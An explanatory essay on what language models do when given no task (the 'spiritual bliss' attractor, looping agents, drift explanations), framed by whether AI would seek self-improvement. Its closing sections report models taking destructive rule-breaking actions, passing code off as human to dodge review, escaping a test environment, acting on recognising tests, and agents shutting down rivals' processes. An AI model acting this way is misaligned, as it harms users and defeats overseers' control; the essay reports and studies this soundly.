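A new weapon could let an attacker win with a tenth of the defender's resources. The rivals would then need only 9 units, which they would already have. To be secure, the settled agent would have to monitor their research and perhaps restrict it. It could stop seeking more capability only if it made sure that nobody else gained too much.

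Even an agent with no visible rivals might not be certain it was alone. Bostrom says strategic considerations complicate such an agent's reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands. The agent might suspect, for example, that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, and what it should do would then depend on what kind of simulation it thought it was in. It might improve itself in case it met a rival, or hold back to avoid provoking one.

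## What do present AI systems do when given no task?

Since 2025, researchers have given language models almost no instructions to see what they do without an assigned task. In some experiments two copies of a model talk to each other, and in others a single model runs in a loop and chooses its own activities. If a drive to self-improvement comes with capability, these experiments might show some trace of it, but the best-known result looks much more like contemplation.

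### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic reported what happened when it connected two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". It analysed 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. In 90–100% of them, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or messages containing only blank space. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

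Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor state is a pattern of behaviour that a system repeatedly drifts into from different starting points. The company had not deliberately trained the model to behave this way and knew of no other state like it.

Even when automated tests gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it drifted into the same state within 50 turns about 13% of the time. In one of these tests, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous reward-seeking. The model began by planning a criminal network with cryptocurrency and dead drops, and finished with a few short lines in the style of Zen verse.

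When Anthropic let the two copies end their conversation at any time, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before sending emoji or falling silent. The most striking transcripts therefore come from conversations the copies could not end.

Opus 4 generally did not choose to be idle. Anthropic had it choose between two tasks at a time, and some of the options were ways of opting out, such as "Do nothing". It ranked 90% of the tasks with positive or ambiguous effects above opting out. It also tended to prefer tasks that let it choose what to do, and slightly preferred easy tasks to hard ones.

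### One model in a loop

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) studied single models over a longer period. Each agent had a memory it could read and edit, and it could send messages to a human operator, who otherwise stayed silent. It ran for ten cycles, and the note it wrote at the end of each cycle became its input for the next. The agent was told that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

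Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs by what the agents did:

- In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies and invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave repellent scents as well as attractive ones. It wrote a program to test the idea and, since it couldn't run code, found four bugs by tracing the steps.
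- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One run of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted what it would do first in its next cycle, got this wrong, and planned a new experiment with a less specific prediction.
- In seven runs, the agent theorised about its own nature. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 moved from the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, which concerns identity over time, to Gödel's theorems and theories of consciousness.

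The agent therefore focused mainly on itself in 11 of the 18 runs. Grok 4 did something different each time, but all six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider kept the randomness of the models' output very low, which tends to make repeated runs more alike and may exaggerate this consistency.

No agent asked for greater capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. This is some evidence against a strong drive to self-improvement, because the agents could have asked the operator, and the Claude Sonnet 4 agents sent about eight messages per run. But 18 runs are too few to rule out an occasional request. If each run had a 15% chance of producing one, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

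Some of the projects also came close to self-improvement in a broad sense. The o3 agent that studied ants set out to build "a rich knowledge base", and an agent that improves its own notes becomes slightly more capable. But this agent may only have been following its prompt, which described it as "designed for continuous exploration".

### Where different models end up

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, asked whether the end of a conversation depends more on the model or on the topic. They had two copies of a model debate 20 controversial questions for 20 turns each, one copy in favour and the other against. This gave the models a task, but no result to reach. Ko and Geiping represented the content of each message as a list of 384 numbers, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared the last messages.

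They conclude that each model has its own end region. Their main score divides the average squared distance between a model's endings and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endings. Every model scored above 1, from 1.5 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the squared distance between two models' endings includes the spread of both. The score is therefore always above 1, and two models with the same distribution of endings would score 2.

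The plots are more convincing, since the models start close together and move apart. They also moved apart when Ko and Geiping replaced the two sides of the debate with neutral roles, and repeated runs of the same model returned to similar regions. When two different models talked, each moved towards the other's region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on habits such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

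Haiku 4.5 showed the same habit when Anthropic compared several generations of Claude in April 2026. For each model, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies of it, with variations on the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those of the newer Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the way the conversations ended changed as well.

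| Model | A common ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Anthropic found no bliss endings in models from the 4.5 generation onwards. The models shared "a lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective". Some pairs invented a small task but dropped it within a few turns. In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet, said goodbye, and then went on exchanging emoji because each kept answering the other's farewell. This is hard to call contemplation, because the copies had stopped thinking about anything in particular.

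Mythos Preview kept going for much longer when a user repeatedly sent it only the word "hi". After about seven turns of confusion, it usually started a pastime, such as a serial story about a village of animals, and developed it over 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number of greetings. Its replies eventually shrank to emoji or a "hi" of its own. The count of greetings seems to have given the model a minimal objective to organise its activity around.

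### Has spiritual bliss disappeared?

In November 2026, Lopez-Sola and colleagues reported that four of the seven models they tested still reached spiritual bliss when talking to themselves. The four were Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reached it in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Anthropic said the state had vanished in the generation of models that includes Claude Sonnet 4.5.

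The other three, Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly did not. In one example, two copies of Grok became absorbed in an imaginary lawsuit about a flood and followed it from one invented court date to the next. This looks more like preoccupation than contemplation.

The two groups used quite different methods.

| | Anthropic | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per model | 200 | 5 |
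| Length | 30 turns | 60 messages, 30 from each copy |
| Instruction | To act freely in an open-ended context | To explore any direction "that calls to you", and to engage "authentically and thoughtfully" |
| What bliss looks like | Long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | Spiritual or meditative language, or highly compressed and symbolic messages |

Anthropic's result is more precise because its sample is larger, but chance isn't a plausible explanation for the disagreement. If Sonnet 4.5 reached bliss in 1% of conversations, only about one in 100,000 sets of five conversations would include three or more that reached it. Conversation length is also an unlikely explanation, because the models reached bliss so early.

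The definitions probably explain part of it. In an example from Lopez-Sola and colleagues, two copies of Sonnet 4.5 end by exchanging short lines about gratitude and peaceful silence. This doesn't fit well with Anthropic's description of bliss, which includes capitals and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a language model to assign each conversation to one of six phases, and counted the last two as bliss. They took care not to count ordinary farewells, but a conversation that shrank to symbols could still qualify if it had contained enough expressions of gratitude before that. Anthropic would have counted some of these conversations as exchanges of emoji.

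The wording of the instruction may also matter, because an invitation to follow whatever "calls to you" already suggests a certain kind of conversation. Small changes at the start can have large effects. With the same instruction, all five of DeepSeek's conversations that opened with "Hello!" reached bliss, but none of the three that opened with an arithmetic problem did.

The number of speakers can make an even bigger difference. Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, found spiritual behaviour in 5% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but in 98% of its monologues. The monologue rate then fell to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8. Other kinds of monologue still brought the behaviour out, including one that offered the model a menu of topics, so newer Claude models seem less prone to it but still capable of it.

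Anthropic first described the bliss state in the welfare assessment of its Opus 4 system card. Its cards for Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) have no section on conversations between copies of a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the November card's welfare assessment.

Ko and Geiping may overstate how common bliss used to be. They write that more than 90% of Claude's conversations with itself went from philosophical discussion through spiritual themes to symbolic messages. Anthropic gave that figure only for the philosophical discussion, and wrote that "most" conversations reached the spiritual themes.

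### Why do the conversations drift?

One explanation, which Ko and Geiping trace to the writer Scott Alexander, is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's tendencies. Suppose every message is 10% more effusive than the one it answers. The conversation becomes about twice as effusive after seven messages, 17 times after 30, and 300 times after 60. If a person replaces one of the copies and always answers 10% less effusively, each exchange multiplies the effusiveness by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so it slowly fades. A bias too small to notice in ordinary use could therefore dominate a conversation between copies.

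This fits several of the results. Opus 4's conversations were much less extreme when the copies could leave after seven turns, and models with different biases would end up in different states. A single model can go through the same process, because it responds to its own earlier text when it writes a long monologue. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes a similar effect in single models, which consistently reported subjective experience when prompts kept directing their attention to their own processing. That effect was stronger in newer and larger models, whereas newer Claude models reach bliss less often, so the two effects may have partly different causes.

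Earlier text also strongly affected how models rated their own experience, whatever those ratings measure. After an agent's tenth cycle, Szeider replaced the model behind it and asked the new model, which had only the old model's history to go on, to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). Grok 4 gave itself a 1 when the history was its own, but an average of 9.3 when the history came from Claude Sonnet 4.

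Amplification doesn't explain why the bias favours cosmic unity rather than some other subject. The source could be the models' training text, since people have written a great deal about whether machines are conscious, and two AIs talking with complete freedom resemble a scene from science fiction. Szeider considers training on human writing the most plausible explanation for what his agents did. But the major models learn from much of the same text and still end up with outcomes as different as lawsuits, emoji and silence. The text may supply the themes without determining which of them a model will follow.

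Later training as an assistant could account for some of these differences. Ko and Geiping cite work by Lu and others showing that models drift away from the assistant character in long conversations, especially when they reflect on themselves. They also discuss the idea that developers never fully defined this character. An assistant helps a user, so without a user the model has to fill in the rest of the character from whatever its training reinforced most. A warm, curious and agreeable character might drift towards gratitude, and a model trained mainly to produce finished work might invent a project.

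This would help explain why the endings change from one generation of Claude to the next. Claude's character can't be the whole explanation, since models from three other companies also reach bliss. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself and not any particular model or prompt. Their own results count against this, because three models mostly avoided bliss under the same prompt and an arithmetic problem kept DeepSeek out of it.

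The remaining possibility is that the models prefer these states. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 its transcripts, the model described the states as joyous, assuming it had any experience at all, and concluded that such conversations should continue. Its drift away from assigned tasks also fits a preference. But when Opus 4 could leave a conversation, it usually did so before reaching bliss, which would be odd if it wanted to get there.

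The model's praise is weak evidence too, because a model trained to be positive and agreeable would probably praise the transcripts anyway. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1's most frequent concern about its own situation is that its reports may be positive only because of its training.

At present, the best explanation seems to be that the models amplify a bias from training. This accounts for both the drift and the differences between models without assuming that any of them wanted the result. The bias could still include a preference, and researchers could test for one by making a model give something up to reach the state, or by interrupting it and seeing whether it returns.

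### Does a contemplative prompt make a difference?

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave eight models two surveys, with and without a 171-word prompt containing the four contemplative principles of Laukkonen and colleagues. In one survey, the models described the world as safer and more alive when given the prompt. The other survey offers 119 positions on subjects such as truth and human nature, and the prompt changed the models' support for more than half of them. One of the largest changes was that the models became less likely to choose achievement as the purpose of life.

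The prompt also led the models to respond safely to a much larger share of 300 harmful requests, while they refused only slightly more of 250 harmless ones. When the prompt instead told the models that they were tax accountants who help clients evade taxes, they responded safely to more of the harmful requests but also refused many more of the harmless ones.

This is a promising result for safety, but it doesn't show that the models became contemplative. A model given a text about emptiness will naturally agree more often that truth is relative. The researchers didn't test whether the prompt made a model less inclined to acquire resources or improve itself.

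Conversations that ended in bliss also improved safety more than other conversations did. Lopez-Sola and colleagues are cautious about this result because the two kinds of conversation came mostly from different models. In DeepSeek, a conversation about arithmetic made the answers safer too, so the spiritual content may have contributed little.

### Could the models have done anything else?

Two copies of a model connected only by text can only write to each other, so they can't buy hardware, edit their own code or train a successor. Even a paperclip maximiser in the same position would produce only text.

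Szeider's agents had a little more freedom, but their tools let them only manage their memories and contact the operator. We therefore can't infer anything from the fact that they didn't improve themselves, though it is slightly informative that they never asked for more than that. A better test would give an agent computing power that it could use either to upgrade itself or to do something else it seemed to like. The test would also have to run for much longer than ten cycles, since an agent might reasonably need that long to work out its situation.

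An attractor state also doesn't show that a system has a final goal. A ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the rim without wanting to be there. An agent with bliss as its final goal would look for quicker ways to reach it and try to get around obstacles. It would also have a reason to prevent interruptions, as a reward maximiser does once it controls its own reward signal. None of these studies reports such behaviour. The projects that some agents started don't show a final goal either, since a model trained to produce finished work may do so out of habit.

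Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge with access to readings of Mythos's internal activity found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. These audits were not open-ended conversations, but it seems at least as easy for a model to recognise an experiment when it is offered complete freedom without explanation.

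### The same models with a task

The aimlessness largely disappears when someone gives the models an objective. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, which dropped its own small projects within a few turns, did its best coding when it worked alone for long periods on a well-defined assignment. It occasionally did more than it was asked to do.

Some models pursue their assignments too hard. In tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of breaking the rules. In one case it tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. An outside tester caught its successor, Mythos 5.1, exploiting a flaw in a closed test environment to read files outside that environment.

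Agents with conflicting assignments can also start to fight each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into harm across a group, much as a small bias might grow in a conversation between copies. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which several agents shared a computer system, each instructed to translate the same program into a different programming language. Nobody had told them about the others. Within four hours of noticing one another, they concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose and began shutting down each other's processes.

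The agents in that experiment had work to finish and rivals in the way, so stopping the rivals was useful to them. The two copies of Opus 4 that exchanged thanks had no task and no use for more computing power. Aimlessness in free conversation would be a poor guide to how hard such a model would try if someone told it to make itself more capable.
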